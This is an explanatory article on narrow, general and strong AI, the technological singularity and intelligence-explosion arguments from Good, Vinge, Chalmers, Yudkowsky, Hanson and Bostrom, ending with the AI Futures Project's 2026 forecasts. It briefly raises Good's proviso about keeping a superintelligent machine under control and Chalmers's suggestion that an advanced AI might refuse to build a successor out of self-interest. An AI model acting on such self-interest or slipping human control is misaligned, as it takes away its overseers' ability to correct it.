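# Narrow AI, strong AI and the technological singularity: definitions and the dispute over how fast the transition comes

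## Narrow AI, strong AI and the two questions about timing

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things people need intelligence for, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. For most of the field's history, each successful system did one kind of thing. AI companies now aim to build systems that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can. Some researchers expect that once such systems take over the work of improving AI, technology will change faster than people can follow or predict. Futurists call this hypothetical period the technological singularity. People disagree about whether it will come, when, and how abruptly, and some of the disagreement is only about words.

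### Narrow AI and general AI

Narrow AI is AI that is competent at only one task or a small range of tasks. The usual example is a chess engine, which beats every human player but can do nothing else. DataFranca's French-language glossary entry *Intelligence artificielle faible* describes such a program as expert at chess but hopeless at cooking.

"Narrow" describes the breadth of a system's abilities, and a narrow system can be extremely good at what it does. In a 2005 essay for *Forbes*, which Treder quotes, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil defined narrow AI as machine intelligence that "equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks". His examples included software that routes phone calls, diagnoses heart disease and lands airplanes.

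Many writers nevertheless use "weak AI" as a synonym for "narrow AI". *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), for instance, applies it to any AI narrower than human intelligence, including chess computers and route planners. "Restricted AI" translates the French term *intelligence artificielle restreinte*, which DataFranca lists beside the French for "weak" and "narrow". A professor in Sherbrooke reports the same usage on the blog tdhock, citing the Québec government's list of AI terms.

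General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the counterpart to narrow AI, but its definitions differ. The international standard on AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), requires only that a system handle a broad range of tasks with "a satisfactory level of performance". According to a note in the same entry, people often mean something stronger, a system that can do every task a human can. A system could meet the first definition many years before the second, and there is a separate dispute over which tests and scores should decide whether it has.

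Some systems also fall between a chess engine and either kind of general AI. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* gives two examples. Some people thought GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, was too versatile to count as narrow, though few thought it was AGI. Gato, a 2022 system from DeepMind, could perform more than 600 different tasks. "Narrow" and "general" are therefore better read as two ends of a scale than as separate categories.

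### Two meanings of strong AI

"Strong AI" is more confusing, because philosophers and futurists use it to mean different things. The philosophical sense comes from John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle had no objection to weak AI, the modest view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind because they let researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. Strong AI was the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" that literally understands things, and that its program also explains how people understand them. Neither view concerns how many tasks the machine can perform.

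Searle's argument against strong AI is the Chinese Room. His target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that the man did not eat it, though the story doesn't include that detail. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. He follows the rules to match symbols purely by shape and hand back others in response. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and the symbols he returns answers. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, yet he has done everything the computer does when it runs its program, so running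 a program cannot by itself be enough for understanding.

Searle first takes up the reply that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the whole system (man, rulebook, scratch paper) does understand Chinese. He answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle thinks this assumes what it needs to prove, because the only reason to credit the second subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He accepts that a machine could think, since he regards brains as machines, and he holds that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think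 too.

Kurzweil's strong AI is a different idea. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) defines it as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence, which is the same as general AI. The wiki of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, calls the term "multiply ambiguous", which seems fair. The meaning of "weak AI" has drifted as well. It can refer to Searle's research tool, the chess engine or, according to Wikipedia, the hypothesis that a machine can act as if it had a mind.

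Forecasts about AI are about ability, so they need only Kurzweil's sense of "strong AI". Searle's thought experiment grants the ability, since it stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Even if he is right and a program understands nothing, if it designed a better way to train AI, the next system would still be more capable. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland made a similar point in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He wrote that advanced AI systems do not have to be "conscious", and that what matters is whether they can replace human brains in tasks such as running a factory or planning a battle.

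Consciousness would matter to the forecasts only if some tasks were impossible without it. AI systems would then keep failing at those tasks, but forecasters could argue about the failures without first settling what consciousness is.

### AGI and superintelligence

Gubrud's paper also contains the earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" known to Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work of a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation.

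Goertzel knew nothing of this when the term came up a second time. According to his *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to AI with broad, human-level abilities, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he said in MIRI's interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. In the book, *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) presented the phrase as a name for a body of work that had lacked one.

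They had two reasons for not adopting Kurzweil's term "strong AI". Its natural opposite is "weak AI", which seemed insulting to the builders of something like Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, though Kurzweil avoided this by pairing "strong" with "narrow". Searle had also already given "strong AI" another meaning. Goertzel acknowledges that "general" is imperfect too, since no real system will be good at every kind of problem. People aren't either, which is partly why definitions of AGI rely so heavily on comparison with them.

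Superintelligence lies further along the scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as a mind which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess engine doesn't qualify because it greatly exceeds people in only one domain. An AI that matched a competent professional in every field would be general AI, but it wouldn't be superintelligent unless it was far ahead of people in nearly all of them. The definition doesn't specify how a mind would gain that lead. A mind no cleverer than a human's but running thousands of times faster might qualify, and so might a very large number of ordinary minds that coordinate well.

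### What makes the models better

The current dispute centres on large neural networks. Such a network is a long chain of simple arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random, so the output is noise. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and computes a score for the error, called the loss. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Predicting text well requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, which the network learns during training.

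Developers then train the network further. They reward answers that human or AI judges prefer, and they give it tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. Training on these tasks strengthens whatever led to correct results.

All of this takes computing power, or compute, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

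operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a network with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. More compute allows a larger network or more training text, and the loss has fallen fairly regularly as compute has grown, over a very wide range of sizes.

The other source of improvement is algorithmic progress: better network designs, better training procedures, better selection of data. It lets a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. If a new method needs a third of the compute that the old one did, it is three times as efficient. Effective compute puts the two together:

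effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency,

where efficiency is relative to the methods of some chosen starting year. In other words, it is the compute that a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's training compute grows fourfold each year and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12 times in one year and 144 times in two. Now suppose the supply of chips freezes and only the algorithms keep improving. Effective compute still triples every year, but takes about four and a half years to grow 144-fold. If AI systems could do enough of the research to raise that yearly factor well above three, progress might be fast even without new chips. One of forecasters' main disagreements is whether this kind of software-only explosion is possible.

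Twelve times the effective compute does not make a model twelve times as capable, and no formula converts effective compute into the ability to do a particular job. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs, so the measured efficiency factor depends on the scale of the run.

### When, and how fast afterwards

Forecasters address two questions, often with very different kinds of answer. The first is when general AI, or some other stated milestone, will arrive. A forecaster's date for this is called a timeline. The second is how long it will then take to get from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. This period is called the takeoff, and its length is called the takeoff speed.

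Kurzweil answers the two questions separately in his 2005 book. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicts that a machine will pass a Turing test (in which it has to pass for human in conversation) by 2029, and that the singularity will follow about sixteen years later, in around 2045. Someone else might put general AI as late as 2060 and still expect superintelligence within months of it. But the two answers are partly linked. If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, they will probably start doing so before they reach human level, and the same feedback then both brings human-level AI sooner and shortens the time from there to superintelligence.

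Forecasts need to define their milestones as carefully as their dates. The EA Forum's wiki describes "high-level machine intelligence", a term from Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, as AI that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. That is much harder than holding a convincing conversation, so a forecaster could, without contradiction, expect it decades after a machine passes the Turing test.

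Most published forecasts are medians, the dates by which forecasters think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. A forecaster might give general AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2034 and 80% by the end of 2060, with the rest going to later dates or never. The median is then 2034, but general AI has perhaps a 7% chance of arriving in that particular year, and its absence at the start of 2035 would not prove the forecast wrong.

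Wikipedia reports four polls from 2012 and 2013 that asked experts for the year by which they would be 50% confident of AGI. The median, which is usually the middle answer when they are put in order, fell between 2040 and 2050, depending on the poll. The mean was 2081, because a few very late dates raise a mean much more than a median. When the question asked for 90% confidence, 16.5% of the experts answered "never". A median can count those answers as very late dates, but they can't be averaged.

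Subtracting the median date for general AI from the median date for superintelligence can give a badly wrong estimate of takeoff speed. For example, a forecaster might consider three scenarios equally likely: general AI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031; general AI in 2034 and superintelligence in 2050; general AI in 2045 and superintelligence in 2046. The median dates are 2034 and 2046, twelve years apart. But the takeoff lasts one year in two of the three scenarios, so the median takeoff is one year.

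## What "technological singularity" means

Kurzweil, who dates the singularity to 2045, defines it as a period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. This definition comes from his 2005 book and is quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a futurist's chapter on the rival definitions. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found nine meanings of the term in the literature, some of which could come true even if others do not.

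### Von Neumann's remark

The earliest known use of "singularity" for technology is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician, who had died in February 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

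Ulam wrote only that one sentence about the conversation. He gives no date for it and doesn't mention intelligent machines. He also puts no quotation marks around the words, so the phrase may be von Neumann's or Ulam's own summary.

Ulam and von Neumann both knew the technical meaning of "singularity". In mathematics it is a point where a function stops behaving normally, often because its value grows without limit. In an especially bad case, called an essential singularity, the function takes values near every possible number however close one gets to the point. On the next page Ulam writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where its values are known. The method cannot extend a function to an essential singularity. Ulam doesn't connect the two passages, but together they suggest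 that the metaphor meant a point at which the past stops being a guide to the future.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good supplied a cause. He had already used the word "explosion" in a 1959 lecture at IBM, for what would happen once machines could design better machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, then gave the version that everyone quotes. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument runs roughly as follows:

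1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. By definition, it will far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. The machine will therefore be able to design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
5. Each better machine will be able to do the same in turn.

Conclusion: there will be an intelligence explosion, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

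Good thought it more probable than not that people would build the machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about that, but the date doesn't affect the rest of the argument. Premises 2 and 3 are hard to dispute. **Almost all the weight rests on the move from "better than people at designing machines" to "able to design something better than itself, again and again".**

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why this step works for the first machine. A designer that is better than people can design a better machine than people can. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design a machine better than itself. This reasoning does not automatically apply to the second machine, because its designer was not a person. The second machine is cleverer than its designer, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. Good wrote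 "unquestionably" at this point, but his definitions don't settle which effect is larger.

The argument also contains no dates or rates. Its premises could all be true even if each new machine took twenty years to design, though few people would call that an explosion.

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Sandberg and Chalmers both omit that condition when they quote him.

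### Vinge's limit on prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, established "singularity" as the name for this transition. In a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*, which Transpolitica quotes, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, described it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

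Vinge recognized that von Neumann had used the word "singularity" first, but thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) wrote that people were the most intelligent actors during the invention of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, but that after the singularity the intelligence of the leading actors would be beyond us. He compared this to the rise of humans, which other animals could not have foreseen.

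Vinge thought speed alone would not produce this. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly superhuman" and contrasted it with a mind of a better kind. He suggested that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years of dog time would probably not yield a single human insight. He thought that most speculation pictured only the faster mind, but that the better kind was the right guide to what the world would be like.

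Vinge's singularity does not strictly require AI. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created, by any route, before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. He based the range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he stood by it in 2010. As of December 2026, four years of it remain.

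Vinge also described how he might be wrong. If brains were far more powerful than most researchers believed, or if machines could not think at all, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. Computers would become very powerful but would not lead to a singularity.

### Three schools that people run together

By 2007 people were using the word for all of these ideas at once, often in the same sentence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, complained about this "Singularity paste" in his essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*, published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He sorted the ideas into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

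| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon (unpredictability) | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
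| Intelligence explosion | Minds that improve intelligence create a feedback loop | The loop runs away and quickly produces superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky says, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's curves for computer hardware to 2099 assumes both that the world after superhuman AI is predictable and that superhuman designers won't make progress faster than those curves.

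Each idea can also hold without the other two. For example, if human engineers kept doubling chip performance every two years for another century and no machine ever did research, there would be accelerating change with reasonably good forecasts and no intelligence explosion.

If technology advanced slowly at a constant rate until one program began to rewrite itself and became superintelligent within a year, that would be an intelligence explosion with no accelerating trend before it. The outcome might be partly predictable. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong event-horizon claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played as well as it does. But anyone could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat an amateur. Knowing a system's goal, and that it is good at achieving it, can be enough to predict the result without predicting the moves. If nobody knows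 a superintelligence's goal, the result can't be predicted this way, and Vinge's position is much stronger.

A system can be unpredictable without superhuman minds. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand set the price and quantity of a product in repeated rounds. For some supply and demand curves, tiny errors in measuring the starting position grow exponentially, so forecasts of the market are worthless beyond a certain horizon.

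Superintelligence could arrive without any acceleration. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, human ability stays fixed while machine ability rises at a constant rate from far below. People are bad at noticing differences between levels of ability well below their own, so for a long time nothing seems to happen. Then the machines pass through the fairly narrow human range and go beyond it. This looks like a sudden jump, but the model has no feedback loop. A surprising burst of AI progress is therefore weak evidence for an intelligence explosion unless there is also evidence that AI is causing the progress.

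### Growth without limit before a fixed date

In the strictest sense, which is mathematical, a singularity occurs when a quantity grows past every limit before some fixed date. Exponential growth does not do this, because a quantity that doubles every two years becomes enormous but is still finite on every date.

Repeated doubling reaches infinity in a finite time only if the doublings speed up. Chalmers quotes an example that Yudkowsky gave in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, who are AI systems running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, the fourth three months and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years.

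Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's argument, because the designers get faster but not more intelligent. He accepts that physics rules out infinite speed. Hardly anyone believes that growth will literally become infinite, and Sandberg warns against dismissing the whole subject just because nothing real does. Theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists take as signs of where the theory stops applying. Similarly, a growth model can fit the past well but fail near its singular date because something it left out becomes important.

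This happened with world population. Several researchers found that its history fitted a curve rising to infinity on a particular date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday 13 November, A.D. 2026". That date passed three weeks ago, and according to Sandberg, population has not fitted the curve since about 1970.

### Chalmers's version of the argument

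Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that critics could see exactly what they would have to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He then argues that:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
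3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers's argument concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. Each step is qualified by "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

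He supports the first premise by pointing out that the brain appears to be a machine, which people could in principle copy, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he relies on "extendible" methods, which people can improve to get more intelligent results. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Machine learning is extendible because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

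The third premise is Good's loop, which depends on what Chalmers calls the most crucial assumption, the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The total gain in intelligence depends heavily on this assumption. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. If the gains instead halve each time (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total increase never exceeds about 21%.

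The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if it works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, so he limits it to measures that roughly match people's intuitive sense of how intelligent something is. Other critics doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link from that ability to the ones people care about, such as doing science.

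This leaves three kinds of obstacle:

- **Structural obstacles** would stop the loop itself. Humans might already be near the maximum possible intelligence, or unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains might shrink with each generation.
- **Correlation obstacles** would make the explosion uninteresting. Programming ability might soar without much improvement in science or anything else that matters.
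- **Manifestation obstacles** would keep systems from using an ability they have. Some are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational: people might ban the research, or an AI+ might decide that creating a successor was not in its interests.

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the maximum possible intelligence. He takes more seriously the objection that gains will shrink, but answers that small differences in ability can have very large effects. Alan Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This example is suggestive, but it doesn't show that gains hold up from one generation of machines to the next, because it compares two people facing the same problem, and each generation of machines would face a harder problem than the last. Chalmers expects that if anything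 prevents a singularity, it will most likely be motivation.

His analysis shows where the argument could fail, but not how likely each failure is or how long a generation takes. Estimating these requires quantitative models, and in 2009 Sandberg found a "notable lack" of them for an intelligence explosion. He did find many models of economic and technological growth, and drew one fairly solid result from them, that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. Researchers have since built models of AI research itself.

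### What people mean in 2026

In 2026, most researchers who debate a singularity are debating Good's feedback loop or its consequences. Thorstad (2024), a philosophical critique, uses "singularity" only for the loop's result, a break in history after which people's fate depends largely on how they deal with artificial agents. "Intelligence explosion" has become the more common term for the loop.

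Company leaders use "singularity" more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that we were now in the singularity, and that it was part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His usage is closest to the accelerating-change sense of the term. In Good's sense, his statement would mean that AI systems were already designing their own successors, each better than the last.

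Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also distinguishes explosions by how many stages of AI production the feedback loop must include. A "software" explosion is the software-only explosion described earlier. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs AI to design better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion needs AI to speed up chip manufacturing as well. Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first, and that loop is also the quickest, because training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory. An explosion within the next year or two would almost have to be a software explosion.

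## The view that an intelligence explosion is a year or two away

Some forecasters expect a software explosion to begin in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that AI will probably overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027. Lifland and his colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Their argument relies on Good's feedback loop, and people were already debating in 2008 whether it could run this fast.

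### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI would at some point go from unremarkable to far smarter than anything else in the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could make the world economy grow much faster, but doubted that one project could outgrow everyone else.

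Yudkowsky argues that a roughly constant level of intelligence produced all of science so far, because natural selection built the human brain and scientists could not use their discoveries to redesign it. An AI that does AI research, by contrast, improves itself with each discovery. Progress then becomes far steeper than anything in the human record if improvements are easy enough to find, but stalls if they get harder to find too quickly. Yudkowsky thought a steady climb in between would require diminishing returns of almost exactly the right strength, which would be an odd coincidence.

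He compared this to a nuclear reactor. If each fission triggers 0.99 further fissions on average, the reaction shrinks to less than 1% of its original size after 500 generations. If each triggers 1.01, the reaction grows about 145-fold over the same period, though the two piles of uranium would look nearly identical.

Hanson replied mainly from economic history. He argued that growth has come from many small innovations in many places, and that the firms behind them usually sell them or see competitors copy them. He also thought that a mind's power lies mostly in its accumulated knowledge and skills, which no single team could build up faster than the rest of the world. One of his test cases was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would make his team better at building tools. The team did important work but never got far ahead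 of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because the tools helped with only a small part of the work and the brains doing the rest stayed the same.

Hanson's view of how AI would develop has been more accurate. Language models got their abilities from enormous amounts of data and many incremental improvements, and several companies have stayed within months of one another. But this doesn't settle what happens when AI does the research itself. Engelbart's example and other precedents don't settle it either, because no earlier tool could do its user's thinking.

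In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the question as what returns a mind gets when it uses gains in thinking ability to improve itself further. His main evidence was human evolution. The human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. If the benefits of a larger brain had shrunk rapidly, natural selection would not have kept favoring larger brains over millions of years despite the energy they use. That is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns between chimpanzees and humans. It's weaker evidence about machines, because natural selection works differently from deliberate research, and much of the human advantage may come from culture, which lets people build on what others have learned. Yudkowsky presented the paper as a call for proper models of the problem.

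### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* put the disagreement into one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. At first people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which the system itself contributes most of it, so that each gain in intelligence also increases optimization power.

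Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power equals its intelligence, I. Its growth then depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of change is proportional to I and growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate is proportional to I² and each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 example. Chalmers's question about whether gains are sustained from one generation to the next is therefore a question about recalcitrance.

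Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. A system might lack only one component and improve enormously once someone adds it. It might learn to read well and then quickly absorb everything people have written. Or the software might arrive when there are already enough chips to run it very fast or in millions of copies. He thought a takeoff, if one happened, would probably be explosive.

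Developers have already used up much of the second source, since today's models train on a large share of all public text. AI companies already keep their chips in use, but could switch them from serving customers to research.

The formula is hard to use for forecasting because nobody can measure intelligence or recalcitrance. The AI Futures Project's models replace them with quantities that people can at least estimate, such as how much AI speeds up a company's programmers.

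### The AI 2027 scenario and the model behind it

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, is a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind it. It depicts a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*). OpenBrain's model Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4. The story has two endings, one in which OpenBrain slows down and one in which it races on. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

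Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction that AGI would arrive that year. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

This view is less extreme than Yudkowsky's. The takeoff lasts months instead of hours, it happens at a leading company with huge data centres, and people stay involved for much of it. Competitors are close behind throughout, as Hanson would have expected. But it keeps Yudkowsky's claim that AI doing AI research can fit many years of progress into one.

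In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier forecasting models with a new one, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced. The model follows progress up a ladder of four milestones:

- **Automated coder.** The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher.** The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
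- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Superintelligence.** AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all of them.

The gap between the first two is mostly research taste, the ability to choose promising problems, design good experiments and interpret the results. An automated coder can implement any experiment somebody thinks of, but a company has only enough chips to run some of them, and with better taste it learns more from those chips.

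The model simulates this as a loop. At each step, the AI's capability determines how much of the coding it can do and how good its taste is. These two factors, human labour and the compute available for experiments together determine how fast algorithms improve. Better algorithms add to effective compute, which produces a more capable AI for the next step. In August 2026 the group added a delay to account for the time needed to train a new AI before anyone benefits from an algorithmic improvement, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

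The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did, largely because of its assumption that AI would speed up research less before that point. Kokotajlo and Lifland still expected a fairly quick takeoff afterwards. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the time from automated coder to superintelligence was a year and a half, and Lifland's was two years.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

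The group's dates then moved earlier three times in 2026. The last row of the table concerns a harder milestone than the others.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder (median) | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated coder (median) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated coder (median) | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
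| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably in 2027 | probably in 2027 | probably in 2027 |

In April, the model used time horizons to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long they take a person. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, publishes these measurements for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) used new data from three models and an improved version of METR's test, and concluded that the horizon was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the horizon needed for an automated coder, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one.

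Changes like these can move a forecast by two years. Suppose that the horizon starts at two hours and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon takes about 11.6 doublings, or 64 months at the old rate. Reaching a one-year horizon takes ten doublings, or 40 months at Kokotajlo's new rate. Part of the difference comes from a judgement about what an automated coder needs, which no benchmark can provide.

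By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become unhappy with this method for the same reason. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they tracked uplift minus 1 and assumed that it grows exponentially.

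Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, uplift minus 1 would rise from 1 to 19 in about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because the doublings get shorter as AI takes over more of the work.

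The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which people disagree about. Anthropic's staff reported a typical speedup of 4 in April. After a correction for an unusually strong model, uplift minus 1 was doubling about every 3.5 months. If those numbers had held in August, the simple method would have given May 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound for uplift was 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimated it because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With that value and a five-month doubling time, the date is spring 2030.

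The group also tried a third method, extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI capability. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for the date, but the same people chose the inputs for every method. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have subconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

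Lifland predicted that the automated coder would arrive more than two years later than Kokotajlo did, because of possible mistakes in the model and difficulty getting enough good training data. Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070, while Kokotajlo's was April 2030. The authors also clarified that their forecasts assumed AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible, which some of them had not previously assumed.

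### The November update

Less than three months later, after an assessment inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup of overall progress due to AI. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

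To speed up progress 1.7-fold, researchers must become a good deal more than 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs chips to run experiments on. Researchers who write code faster still have to wait for the same chips.

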